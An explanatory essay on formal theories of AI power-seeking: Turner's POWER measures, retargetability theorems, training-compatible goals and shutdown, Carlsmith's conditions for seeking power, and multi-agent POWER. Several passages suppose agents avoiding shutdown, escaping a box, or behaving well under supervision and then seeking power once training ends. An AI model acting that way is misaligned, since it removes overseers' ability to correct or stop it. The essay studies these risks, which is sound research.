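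Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, accepted that training methods such as Q-learning and PPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, are functions of a goal and a history. But he usually thinks of agents as the results of such methods. For example, a network that has finished training on an Atari game just plays the game. It may contain a goal that someone could change by altering a few bits, but that isn't obvious.

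Turner largely agreed. He still thought the split between an algorithm and its goal was a useful abstraction for explaining what people mean by power, even if nobody's brain divides so cleanly. He was offering a conceptual tool at that early stage, and said that anyone who wanted to implement the measure, by working out a system's learning algorithm and what a separate goal input would mean for it, would have to take the objection seriously.

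This reply is good enough for the concept. We often talk about what a person could have done if she had wanted to, without knowing how her brain stores what she wants. But to measure power, we have to choose whether to keep the agent's network fixed or retrain it for each reward function, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the laboratory robot knows the code to the kitchen door and its designers have trained it to go to the kitchen. If we keep its network fixed, the robot will go to the kitchen whatever the reward function is. With uniform rewards, its POWER in the corridor is 1/2, the same as in the off state. If we retrain it for each reward function, it will go to whichever of the two rooms has the higher reward, and its POWER is 2/3.

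Neither answer is fully satisfactory. The first implies that the robot would lose no power by being off, which is odd because it reliably achieves what its designers built it to achieve. The second credits the robot with abilities that belong partly to its engineers, who choose the new reward and carry out the training.

Retraining may also fail to produce an agent that pursues the intended goal. In his thesis, Turner imagines agents that are rewarded for completing tasks but learn to pursue goals that match those rewards only in training. He told AXRP that even if designers could specify the goal of seeing red through a webcam, the agent they trained might not pursue it. We can still calculate suboptimal POWER then, because we score the policy by the reward function we meant to instil. But the result measures what the engineers could achieve by training the agent, which may be much less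 than the agent could achieve for the goal it actually learned.

The objection is weaker for the language agents that Tarsney describes, which can be given a goal in ordinary words. We could put such an agent in the same situation a hundred times, give it a different instruction each time, and score the results. The test would cover only goals that people can put into words, and the agent might misread or refuse some of the instructions.

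### Whether the agent in the box already has the power

When Rob Miles asked whether an agent with a good escape plan already has the power that escaping would give it, Turner appealed to what he called conservation of expected evidence. At any time, the agent's estimate of its eventual reward is the expected value given what it knows then. If its beliefs are consistent, today's estimate must equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities.

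Suppose the agent's plan has a 30% chance of working, a life outside the box is worth 1, and a life inside is worth 0.2. Before it tries the plan, the agent's estimate of the value it can expect is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Afterwards the estimate will be 1 or 0.2. It will therefore rise by 0.56 or fall by 0.24, and the expected change is zero.

A farsighted agent can't expect its optimal POWER to rise either, and it will often fall, because the agent can take only one action and that action is usually best for some reward functions but not for others. (If the agent discounts more heavily, its POWER can rise simply because a delay is over.)

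This reasoning assumes the agent has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows. A bounded agent may not have, which is why working out the exit code could raise its suboptimal POWER from 1/2 to 3/4 while it was still in the box.

The agent can expect this increase, although Turner described such gains as surprises. Only a rise in the agent's forecast of its eventual reward has to be a surprise. If the agent knows it can finish the calculation, it has already taken the code into account in its forecast. Suboptimal POWER doesn't include the code because it is based on the policies the agent has now.

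### Competence in only one place

Turner and colleagues place no restriction on how good pol's policies are, or on whether they are equally good everywhere. Suppose a building has an east corridor with two rooms and a west corridor with a hundred. In the east corridor pol always sends the agent to the better room, and in the west corridor it sends the agent to the first room whatever the goal. With uniform rewards, the agent's POWER is 2/3 in the east and 1/2 in the west, although an optimal agent would have about 0.99 in the west. A modeller could therefore make almost any state that offers a real choice the most powerful one by picking a suitable pol.

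Power measured by findable policies depends on the policy function pol. This isn't a fault if pol describes an actual agent. Someone who has spent her whole life in one small town may well be able to achieve more there than in a large city she has never visited. But to make general claims about bounded agents, we need to restrict which policy functions we admit, because if pol can be anything, we may learn nothing about the environment from the results.

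Turner informally describes pol's output as "the best policy which the agent knows about", which suggests a constraint on pol. We could suppose that in each state the agent knows where some of the actions lead, and require pol to return the best policy that uses only those actions. This excludes a function that always returns the worst policy. Suboptimal POWER then equals optimal POWER in a smaller environment without the unknown actions, so the theorems about optimal policies apply there. This is why a permutation argument favoured the left at the fork once the agent couldn't reach D and E.

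But this restriction still allows an agent that knows every door in the east corridor and only one in the west. To exclude that agent, we could also require that if two parts of the environment are exact copies, swapping their rewards swaps what the agent does in them. Two identical corridors would then always give the agent the same power.

Requiring equal treatment is unrealistic, because real agents often know one of two similar places better than the other. It might even exclude the agent at the fork. If we consider only which end states an agent can reach, as in the theorems about optimal policies, then C, D and E are interchangeable, and no admissible agent could know how to reach C but not the other two. To allow that agent, we have to treat the number of actions leading to each end state as part of the environment.

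We also shouldn't require an agent to be equally competent everywhere, because one of the classic arguments for acquiring resources depends on its competence varying. On AXRP, Filan gave the example of an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It needs a great many computers, yet the optimal policy is just to write down the correct digits. Turner thought the problem was partly that the formalism leaves out an agent's thinking about its own thinking, such as the thought that more computers would give it more abilities. He didn't blame optimality itself, since he had found similar tendencies under other ways of making decisions.

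Because pol can be uneven, it can represent the effect of those computers. We can define it to return policies that write the correct digits in states where the agent has a thousand computers and guess in all other states. Acquiring the computers then increases the agent's suboptimal POWER. But we have assumed that the computers help, without explaining why.

### Counting what the agent would learn

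In the talk, an algorithm produces the policy from a history and a goal, so the agent's competence follows from what it has seen and how it thinks. This version can also count future learning. A fixed pol mostly leaves that out, because its policies depend only on the present state. They can include blind search, such as entering random codes until the door opens, but they can't keep track of which codes have failed.

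Suppose an agent eats one meal a day. In a canteen it can choose between two labelled dishes. A second dining room has ten unlabelled buttons, each permanently assigned to a different dish. The agent knows how much it likes each dish but not which button delivers it, and the room looks the same every day. Only the dishes carry rewards, which are independent and uniformly distributed.

With a fixed policy, the agent gets 2/3 per meal in the canteen. In front of the buttons, it has to follow the same policy every day and has no reason to press different buttons for different goals, so it gets 1/2.

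A learning agent can press a new button each day until its favourite dish arrives and then keep pressing that one. By day *t* it has a *t*/10 chance of having found the right button. The favourite is worth 10/11 on average and each of the others 5/11, so the expected reward on day *t*, up to the tenth, is

(5/11)(1 + t/10)

This is 1/2 on the first day, more than 2/3 from the fifth, and 10/11 from the tenth onward. The table gives the average reward per meal.

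| Method | Canteen | Buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy function | **0.67** | 0.50 |
| Learning algorithm, first 5 days | **0.67** | 0.59 |
| Learning algorithm, first 30 days | 0.67 | **0.84** |
| Optimal policy | 0.67 | **0.91** |

The fixed policy function ranks the canteen higher. The learning algorithm ranks the buttons higher if the agent stays for at least nine days.

Turner describes the algorithm only briefly in the talk and doesn't say whether it runs once or again after every observation. If it runs once and returns a policy that depends only on the present state, we have a fixed pol again. To count learning, we must run it repeatedly or let the policy respond to everything the agent sees later. We could also keep the appendix's definition and make the agent's memory part of the state, so that the room after three failed attempts is a different state from the room on the first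 day. That would make the environment much larger, and we would have to choose reward functions that ignore these differences in memory, just as a sensible reward distribution ignored the lamps in the library.

Counting future learning raises Miles's question again. Suppose the boxed agent needs an hour to work out the exit code from a number displayed in the box. With a fixed pol, its suboptimal POWER is 1/2 until it has the code. If we run its learning algorithm for a year, its average reward is close to 3/4, so it seems to have had the power to leave before it began the calculation. If we stop after half an hour, the figure is 1/2 again. A guard leaving for the night should use the version that counts learning, with a horizon that lasts until morning. A fixed pol is more useful for predicting what the agent would do if someone left the door open for a minute.

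### Whether an agent could measure its own power

With a fixed pol, an agent could estimate its own power by evaluating only the policies it already has. It could sample goals, find its policy for each, and predict how well that policy would do. The estimate would be wrong if the agent's picture of the world were wrong, as with the gambler who trusts a worthless betting system.

To count future learning, the agent also has to estimate the value of options it hasn't found. This is sometimes easy. With the ten buttons, for example, the agent can work out in advance that the best dish will be worth 10/11 on average, because it knows how many dishes there are.

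The agent at the fork has less evidence. Suppose it has tried a thousand random actions on the right, all of which led to C. It can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the actions lead anywhere else, so another hundred random tries would have at most about a 26% chance of finding something new. But it can't tell how many other end states there are, since even a tiny fraction of 10^(10^10) actions is an enormous number. The 26% limit also applies only to random tries, and the agent can't tell what it would find if it thought of a better way to search.

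Measuring power by how well a machine would actually do is also circular if the machine is penalised for gaining power. The penalty depends on how well the machine would do, which depends on what it would choose, which depends on the penalty. The reader of TurnTrout's talk who wanted such a penalty relied on the machine's own expectations instead, to avoid these paradoxes of self-reference.

The reader also pointed out that the first step towards the omnipotence button might not incur a large penalty if it were also the first step towards the machine's ordinary task. The machine could then expect the penalty to stop it from going any further towards the button, and so assign almost no penalty to the first step. This is circular, because the machine's estimate would be low because it expected the penalty to work, but the size of the penalty depends on that estimate.

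Turner had already built agents that make a simpler estimate of this kind. In *attainable utility preservation*, a method he presents in his thesis, an agent gets a reward for its task, minus a penalty for changing its ability to achieve other goals, which can be random, compared with doing nothing. In one test he described on AXRP, the agent would be shut down unless it acted. With the original reward alone, it would have avoided shutdown. At many penalty levels it let the shutdown happen, because staying on would have left it more able to achieve other goals than doing nothing would.

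Turner expects the method to work wherever an agent can learn good estimates of how well it could achieve its goals. But those estimates can leave out routes the agent hasn't discovered. At the fork, an agent that didn't know how to reach D or E would see going right as a loss of ability. If it later found the action that leads to D, its estimate would rise only after it had the new option.

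## Whether bounded and trained agents seek power

At the fork, the optimal agent and the agent that can't find D or E tend to go opposite ways, because each usually picks the side where it knows how to reach more end states. An agent therefore doesn't have to be optimal to show this tendency. This matters because the original theorems cover only optimal policies in fully observed environments, and trained agents are rarely optimal and rarely observe their whole environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) identifies a weaker property, retargetability, that is enough to produce such a tendency. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing a parameter, such as its reward function, can redirect its choice to other outcomes.

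### Counting without optimality

Turner and Tadepalli start with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, and an agent that maximises utility chooses death in the two where death is worth 10.

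The proof pairs each of these two orders with others in which Pac-Man survives. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes the cherry the best outcome, and swapping those of death and the apple makes the apple the best. Each entry in the table lists the utilities of death, the cherry and the apple.

| Pac-Man dies | After swapping death and cherry | After swapping death and apple |
|---|---|---|
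| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | 5, 0, 10 |

The swaps produce four different orders, so at least twice as many orders favour survival as favour death.

The general theorem has the same structure. Let A be one set of outcomes and B another, usually larger. Suppose there are *n* permutations of the agent's parameter that meet three conditions:

1. Each permutation turns any setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.
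2. The new settings are still among those the decision-maker could have.
3. Different permutations never produce the same new setting.

If *k* settings in an orbit favour A, the permutations turn them into *nk* different settings that favour B. Every orbit therefore contains at least *n* times as many settings that favour B as favour A. If there are no ties, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the settings in each orbit favour B.

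The theorem doesn't require the parameter to be a goal, or the agent to be good at achieving it. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers saves him, so the theorem applies with *n* = 5, although this agent has no preferences.

### Rules that meet the condition and rules that don't

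Turner and Tadepalli check several decision rules. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility divided by a "temperature", so it usually picks good outcomes but sometimes makes mistakes. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. Another agent draws a few outcomes at random and takes the best. The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under each rule, with a temperature of 1, a satisficing threshold of 3 and two random draws that may give the same outcome. Each column covers two of the six orders.

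| Rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose the lowest utility | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Satisfice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Take the better of two random draws | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Choose at random | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always go left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row except the last averages two thirds. These rules treat the three outcomes alike apart from their utilities, so they choose each outcome equally often across the orbit, and Pac-Man is alive in two of the three. An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves a more general result for any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options. If B contains *n* copies of A, and the relabellings that produce the copies leave the full list of options unchanged,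 then B wins at least *n* times as often as A in every orbit. The result also covers quantilisers, which choose at random from some top fraction of the options.

The theorem's "most" may mean fewer than half of all the orders. The satisficer is more likely to survive than to die in only two of the six orders, and the chances are equal in the other four. The theorem still holds because ties don't count and no order makes death more likely.

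An agent that always goes left fails the condition because changing its utilities never redirects it. An agent that never touches its off switch, whatever its goal, would likewise fail the condition for disabling the switch. Failing the condition can therefore be a sign of safety as well as incompetence.

### Choosing the larger set is not maximising suboptimal POWER

Turner and Tadepalli say that a trained policy seeks power when its actions lead to states with high average optimal value. Their theorem is about which outcomes an agent chooses, and they measure the power of its position by what an optimal agent could achieve there. It doesn't follow that the agent goes where its *own* policies would achieve the most.

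The random agent survives with probability 2/3, but it gains no suboptimal POWER by surviving, just as it gained none by going right at the fork. The agent that chooses the lowest utility also tends to survive, doing so in four of the six orders, even though surviving lowers its suboptimal POWER. Once it has survived, it takes the worse of the cherry and the apple, which is worth 1/3 on average, while death is worth 1/2 on average.

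An agent that always picks the best outcome it knows how to reach is more likely to choose the side with more suboptimal POWER. Suppose it can find L end states on the left and R on the right, all with independent uniform rewards, and it cares only about where it ends up. It goes right with probability R/(L + R), and its suboptimal POWER is L/(L + 1) on the left and R/(R + 1) on the right. Both quantities are larger on the side where it can find more end states, which at the fork is the left, since L is 2 and R is 1. But this link depends on the agent making good use of what it knows, which retargetability doesn't assume. Turner's earlier bound on near-optimal policies doesn't establish the link either, because it compares the two versions of POWER and applies only to agents that are close to optimal.

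### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer moves through the rooms of a temple, avoiding traps and collecting treasure. The game was notoriously hard for learning algorithms because it rarely rewards the player. At the start, the player can climb down a ladder, go left, go right, jump, or press up, which does nothing.

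If an agent's reward depends only on its first action, then for every reward function that makes climbing down the best choice, at least four others in the same orbit make a different action best. The same ratio holds for an agent that learns the rewards by trying actions, mostly repeating the best one so far and occasionally picking one at random.

Now suppose that every first action except climbing down kills the explorer. An agent rewarded for particular actions will usually do something else and die. If the rewards are attached to later outcomes, most reward functions favour climbing down, because only a living explorer can reach the rest of the temple. The prediction for the same environment therefore reverses depending on whether the agent's goal concerns actions or outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli note that retargetability over actions seems less concerning than retargetability over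 final outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

In the next case, the agent's reward depends on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more final screens are possible if the explorer leaves the first room. If leaving allowed 500 times as many final screens as staying, at least 500 times as many reward functions in each orbit would favour leaving. Much of this number comes from counting every combination of score, inventory and position as a separate outcome, including many that would be equally good under any realistic goal. The count is much smaller if the reward depends only on the four kinds of item the explorer can carry: keys, swords, torches and amulets. There are then at most 24 ways to reassign the four rewards.

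When rewards are for items, a learning algorithm meets the condition only if it can find the other rooms. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, doesn't explore well enough to train a policy that leaves the first room. Rewarding it for a sword can't redirect it, because it never reaches one. The other rooms are opportunities that DQN can't exploit, so it fails the condition.

Turner and Tadepalli then imagine a better algorithm that can explore three more rooms. In the first room the agent can get only a key, while the other rooms also offer a sword. They assume that each item has a different positive reward and that the agent leaves whenever the sword is worth more than the key. If it stays, the key must be worth more, so swapping the two rewards makes it leave. (An agent that could plan to collect both items would leave for any positive rewards.) They expect a still better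 exploration algorithm, such as Go-Explore, to be even more retargetable.

From this, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. The claim about retargetability is plausible, because a method that can teach many tasks must respond to many different rewards. But the same flexibility helps designers who want an agent that accepts being switched off. Turner and Tadepalli stress that retargetability is a property of the training process and not, like power-seeking, of the trained policy. So a training process can be highly retargetable even if every agent people produce with it is harmless.

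They also conjecture that, under mild conditions, a procedure that would favour the larger set if it ran forever already does so after some finite time. That would extend the result to algorithms that people stop early, though the finite time might be far too long to matter, as it would be at the fork.

### Goals that training leaves open

Designers choose a reward, train on it and correct the behavior they see, so the goals a trained agent might have are not a random sample of all possible goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) accounts for this by assuming that the agent learns a goal and defining the *training-compatible* goals as the reward functions for which all of the agent's behavior in training is optimal.

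Their example is CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour was compatible with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then consider a trained agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that it can't return from there to any state it saw in training. The rewards of the states it can reach from there therefore had no effect on the rewards it received in training, so they argue that swapping those states' rewards turns one training-compatible goal into another. This lets them apply Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, with the training-compatible goals as the permitted settings.

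The swap exchanges the reward for shutdown with the reward for a *recurrent* state, one the agent can keep returning to. V is the discounted number of visits the agent can expect to make to that state, with a visit on the next step counting as 1. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once, so, apart from a common factor, shutting down is worth r(shutdown) and going to the recurrent state is worth V × r(recurrent). If V is greater than 1 and rewards are never negative, shutdown can be optimal only when its reward is larger than the recurrent state's. After the swap, staying on is worth V times the larger reward, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

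A recurrent state counts towards the theorem only if the agent is patient enough for V to exceed 1. If the agent can enter a room on the next step and stay there, V is 1/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 for any positive discount rate. If the room is two steps further away, V is γ²/(1 − γ), and the discount rate has to exceed 0.62. For a room ten steps further away, it has to exceed about 0.84. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that an agent with *n* qualifying states avoids shutdown for n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals, or 90% with nine such states.

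This figure is a lower bound (ties aside), and much of the preference for staying on comes from the assumption that shutdown gives its reward only once. Suppose there is a single room next door, γ is 0.99, and the rewards for the room and for shutdown are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. V is then 100, so shutdown is optimal only if its reward is at least a hundred times the room's. This happens for 0.5% of goals, while the count guarantees only that it happens for at most half. In the laboratory robot's environment, where the off state gives its reward at every step, the share would be about half.

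The assumption that rewards are never negative also matters. If every state, including shutdown, gives a reward of −1, an agent that shuts down receives −1 once, while an agent that stays on receives it at every step. Permuting the rewards among the states changes nothing, so every permutation favours shutdown. The goal of finishing a job with as little effort as possible is somewhat like this.

Swapping the rewards of two outcomes can also turn a training-compatible goal into one that training has ruled out. Suppose the robot passed a side door throughout training and never opened it. A very high reward for the room behind the door would have made opening it the best action, so training has ruled out that goal, although the robot never saw the room. If the robot can also reach the room from the new state, swapping the room's reward with the reward for shutdown could produce such a goal.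 The argument avoids this problem if the agent couldn't have reached the new states from the training states, or if we compare only the outcomes that occurred in training.

### Whether training picks at random

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects uniformly among the compatible goals, and they list this as an assumption for later work to relax. The set of compatible goals has no uniform probability distribution unless rewards have an upper limit, since doubling every reward in a compatible goal gives another compatible goal. But it would be enough to assume that swapping rewards among the unseen states doesn't change how likely a goal is. This weaker assumption is close to the condition that Tarsney places on his random agent.

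CoinRun is a reason to doubt even this weaker assumption. If the agent's rewards for unfamiliar levels had been shuffled arbitrarily, it would have had no reason to run to the end of them. It ran to the end because it carried over a simple pattern from familiar levels. Training had favoured goals that treat similar states alike, so an agent that has learned to accept shutdown in familiar states might also accept it in new ones. But it might instead have learned a pattern that only looked like accepting shutdown, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level, which looked like pursuing the coin.

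Training might also favour power-seeking goals more than a random draw would. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with a broad, misaligned goal would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would then receive high rewards, which would reinforce that goal. Once the agent noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. This argument requires an agent that understands its own training, whereas the agent in Krakovna and Kramar's model simply encounters a state where its past rewards no longer constrain it.

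Whether the agent learns a goal at all is also an open question. In an online exchange with Turner, one critic pointed out that a randomly initialised network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck early and never represent goals. Such a network might resemble DQN in the first room. The theorem about training-compatible goals would not apply to it, no matter how many recurrent states it could still reach.

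### When power is worth trying for

Even an agent with a goal that power would serve may have better options than seeking it. In the second essay of a series on how to solve the alignment problem, Joe Carlsmith lists conditions for an AI system to seek power in ways its designers don't intend. The system's behaviour has to come from making plans and carrying them out, and the plans it considers have to include ones for gaining power. It also has to care about the consequences of its actions over a period long enough to gain power and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to acquire more computers, however useful they would be.

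The retargetability theorem requires none of this, as the random agent shows. Carlsmith describes agents that seek power *because* it would help them. He thinks that existing AI agents meet many of these conditions and that future ones probably will by default. He is less sure about the further condition that seeking power must be better, by the system's own standards, than the best alternative.

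His example is an employee who could try to steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50–50 chance of getting away with it. She would have to lie and steal, and if she succeeded, she would have to leave her normal life and live under another identity. She might go to prison if she failed. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she objects to the methods, how much she fears failure, and how satisfied she is with her job.

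We can put illustrative numbers on this. Let *p* be her chance of success, and suppose she is rational if she tries only when

p × (value of success) + (1 − p) × (value of failure) > value of her job

If success is worth 0.9 after subtracting the moral and practical costs, failure is worth 0 and her job is worth 0.7, she needs a 78% chance of success to attempt the theft. With a 50% chance she stays in her job, although she would be better off if the theft were certain to work. If she disliked her job and valued it at 0.4, she would need only a 44% chance, so she would attempt the theft at 50%.

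The same consideration changes how many goals make it worthwhile to avoid being switched off. Suppose the laboratory robot can accept being switched off or try to reach the corridor, where it can choose between the kitchen and the library. Its attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its reward depends only on its final state, and the rewards are independent and uniform. The table shows the share of reward functions for which the attempt is worthwhile.

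| Result of a failed attempt | p = 1 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is switched off anyway | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Another state with a random reward | 67% | 63% | 58% | 52% |
| The worst possible outcome, worth 0 | 67% | 50% | 33% | 7% |

If failing leaves the agent no worse off, even a small chance of success, *p*, makes trying the better choice for the original two-thirds of goals. If failing leads to the worst outcome, trying is better for most goals only when *p* is above 75%. For a bounded agent, *p* depends on what the agent knows as well as on the environment. A robot without the door code has almost no chance, while the optimal policy for the same building succeeds every time.

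Carlsmith uses this framework to explain why many classic arguments about AI risk focus on a system so capable that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a system can ignore the consequences of failure, and it can probably find a route that avoids anything it objects to doing. It then has reason to take over even if it only slightly prefers having that power to its best alternative. A slight preference isn't enough if success is uncertain or only a few routes are available.

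Under this framework, designers can also reduce the risk without giving a system perfect values. They can make power harder to take, make failure more likely or worse for the system, improve the alternative to seeking power, or give the system stronger objections to the methods of taking it. Carlsmith compares this with crime, which societies limit both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Each of these measures can change what an agent does while barely changing the power available to an optimal policy.

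### Turner's later view of his theorems

Turner at first drew a strong conclusion from the theorems, writing in the abstract of his thesis that they suggest an agent would very probably resist correction, since most agent goals conflict with ours (Turner, 2022). A footnote in the paper with Tadepalli already qualifies this, citing his argument that the reward in reinforcement learning changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations.

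He has since become much more critical. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He says the first paper on power-seeking relies heavily on the mistaken idea that a trained agent is trying to get reward, and he thinks the paper on retargetability makes the same mistake to a lesser degree. When the critic in the online exchange told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, he disagreed, but he later added that the critic had been right and that not listening had made his work far less useful. He has also said that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking.

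Turner's main objection to counting arguments is that they count the wrong things. He applies it to the claim that, because more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty, training will probably produce AI systems that scheme against their makers. He compares this to a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers. Almost every function that fits those 992 examples gives wrong answers on most of the other pairs, so counting functions would lead us to expect the network to fail on new sums, but it learned to add. Turner thinks a sound argument would have to consider how many parameter settings produce each kind of behaviour, which is much harder to work out. He has said, jokingly, that two of his own papers make irrelevant counting arguments.

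The comparison seriously weakens the assumption that training selects uniformly among compatible goals, because a network's learning process clearly doesn't select uniformly among compatible functions. It doesn't show which goals training will favour instead. The CoinRun agent also generalised in an orderly way but still ended up with the wrong goal.

Turner hasn't withdrawn the proofs and still finds the theorems interesting. He thinks the later results are informative about decision-makers that care about particular consequences, such as how many diamonds a choice will produce. By September 2024, he said he was less pessimistic about the technical problem of aligning advanced AI and that most of the risk he still saw came from misuse. He also worries about people who turn language models into autonomous agents and tell them to carry out large projects.

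### What an experiment on language models would have to vary

The theorems are about how choices change across an orbit of goals, so an experiment to test them would have to keep the environment fixed and permute the goal. Watching a language-model agent avoid shutdown during a single task wouldn't be enough, but an experimenter can retarget such an agent just by changing its instructions.

Suppose an agent in a simulated office can end its session in one of three ways: by letting itself be switched off, by filing a report, or by sorting an archive. It can do either job only if it avoids being switched off. The experimenter assigns 10, 5 and 0 points to the three endings in each of the six possible orders and runs the agent many times with each. The runs could produce several patterns:

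| Explanation | Runs in which the agent stays on |
|---|---|
| It pursues the points | All runs in the four orders where being off isn't worth the most, and none in the other two |
| It picks an ending at random | About two thirds of the runs in every order |
| It values staying on for its own sake | All runs in every order |
| It treats shutdown as an overriding instruction | No runs in any order |

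The agent that pursues points and the one that picks at random both stay on in about two thirds of all runs, so the experimenter can't tell them apart by how often they stay on. The experimenter has to check whether an agent's choice changes when the points change.

In simpler experiments, an agent told to finish a task may resist being switched off because it treats the task as the more important instruction, rather than because it wants to survive. Clearer instructions might correct that fault. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by stating which instruction takes priority and by including goals that being switched off would serve best. An agent that stayed on even with such a goal would not be doing so for instrumental reasons.

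Even a clear result for the agent that pursues points would show only that it is retargetable among three endings it already knows how to reach. To learn whether it seeks power that is harder to get, the experimenter would also have to vary the agent's chance of success and how much it loses by failing.

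## Measuring power when other agents are present

A chess player who can easily beat a beginner may have no chance against a grandmaster, although the board and the rules are the same. An MDP models only one agent, so to calculate the player's POWER we have to assume how the opponent will move and treat those moves as part of the environment. The result therefore depends on how skilled we assume the opponent is.

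Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project he carried out under Turner's mentorship, makes this assumption explicit. Each player draws a goal at random, and all the players then act at the same time. A player's reward can depend on its own goal and on everyone's actions. A strategy says what a player does for each goal it might have, and σ is the list of everyone's strategies. Player *i*'s POWER is then

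POWER(i, σ) = E over i's goals of [ max over i's actions of i's expected reward ]

where the expected reward takes the other players' strategies as fixed. The player's own strategy makes no difference to the result, because the maximum replaces it.

Stavrianos illustrates this with a team project. Your POWER is highest if your teammates do whatever you ask and lowest if they sabotage whatever you want. Usually they have their own goals, and your POWER is somewhere in between. Turner first considered defining power as what you could achieve if everyone else did their best to stop you. Under that definition, a chess player would have the same power against any opponent.

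### Power that comes from other people's mistakes

Suppose Ann and Ben each choose the kitchen or the library at the same time. A coin toss they both see decides who wants the rooms to match and who wants them to differ. Whoever gets their wish wins one point, so their rewards always add up to 1, which makes this a *constant-sum* game. The table shows their POWER if each has a fixed habit, whichever goal the coin gives them.

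| Ann chooses the kitchen | Ben chooses the kitchen | Ann's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the third row, Ben could win 80% of the time by going to the kitchen when he wants a match and to the library when he doesn't. Ann could win 70% of the time by exploiting Ben's habit in the same way. They can't both do this, but POWER measures how well each could do with the best reply to what the other is doing now.

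Stavrianos proves that in any constant-sum game the players' total POWER is at least the constant, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player replies as well as possible to the others. This is because each player's best reply earns at least as much as their actual strategy, and the players' actual earnings add up to the constant. Any excess is therefore reward that the players are failing to collect from each other's mistakes.

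If Ann improves her play from 80% to 50%, her own POWER stays the same and Ben's falls. Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities available to them. One reader found it obvious that better play in such a game leaves less for everyone else. Turner was surprised, having expected the total to stay constant whatever the players did.

The result changes if we measure power by what the players would actually achieve. Neither Ann nor Ben adapts to the coin, so each wins half their points in every row of the table and has a suboptimal POWER of 0.5. If Ben noticed that Ann chose the kitchen 80% of the time and exploited it, his would rise to 0.8 and hers would fall to 0.2. The total would still be 1, because the rewards players actually receive in a constant-sum game always add up to the constant. By this measure, learning can move power from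 one player to another without making it scarcer.

Most situations are not constant-sum. Stavrianos suspected that if all players have identical rewards, each has as much POWER as in its best case, but this needs a further assumption about coordination. Suppose two players each get 1 if both go to the library, 0.5 if both go to the kitchen and 0 otherwise. If both have settled on the kitchen, neither can do better by switching rooms alone, so each has a POWER of 0.5, although both would prefer the library. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, a follow-up to his project, proposes as a hypothesis a general relationship between how far players' goals agree and how scarce POWER is.

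Power can also matter among agents that share a goal. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis) points out that training a team only for task reward can concentrate power so much that one agent's failure ruins the result for everyone. The paper argues for limiting that concentration directly.

### A human and an AI in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence* (2022), Harris and simonsdsuo (a forum username) calculate POWER for a simulated human and a simulated AI that share a grid. The human first learns an optimal policy for each of many random reward functions, while the AI is not yet optimising anything. Because the researchers assume that the AI learns far faster than the human, they then freeze the human's policies and train the AI against them, again for many reward functions.

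This gives the two agents different kinds of power. The AI's figure uses policies that are optimal given what the human does. The human's figure is a form of suboptimal POWER, because its policy function returns policies the human learned before the AI learned to act, which were optimal then but may no longer be.

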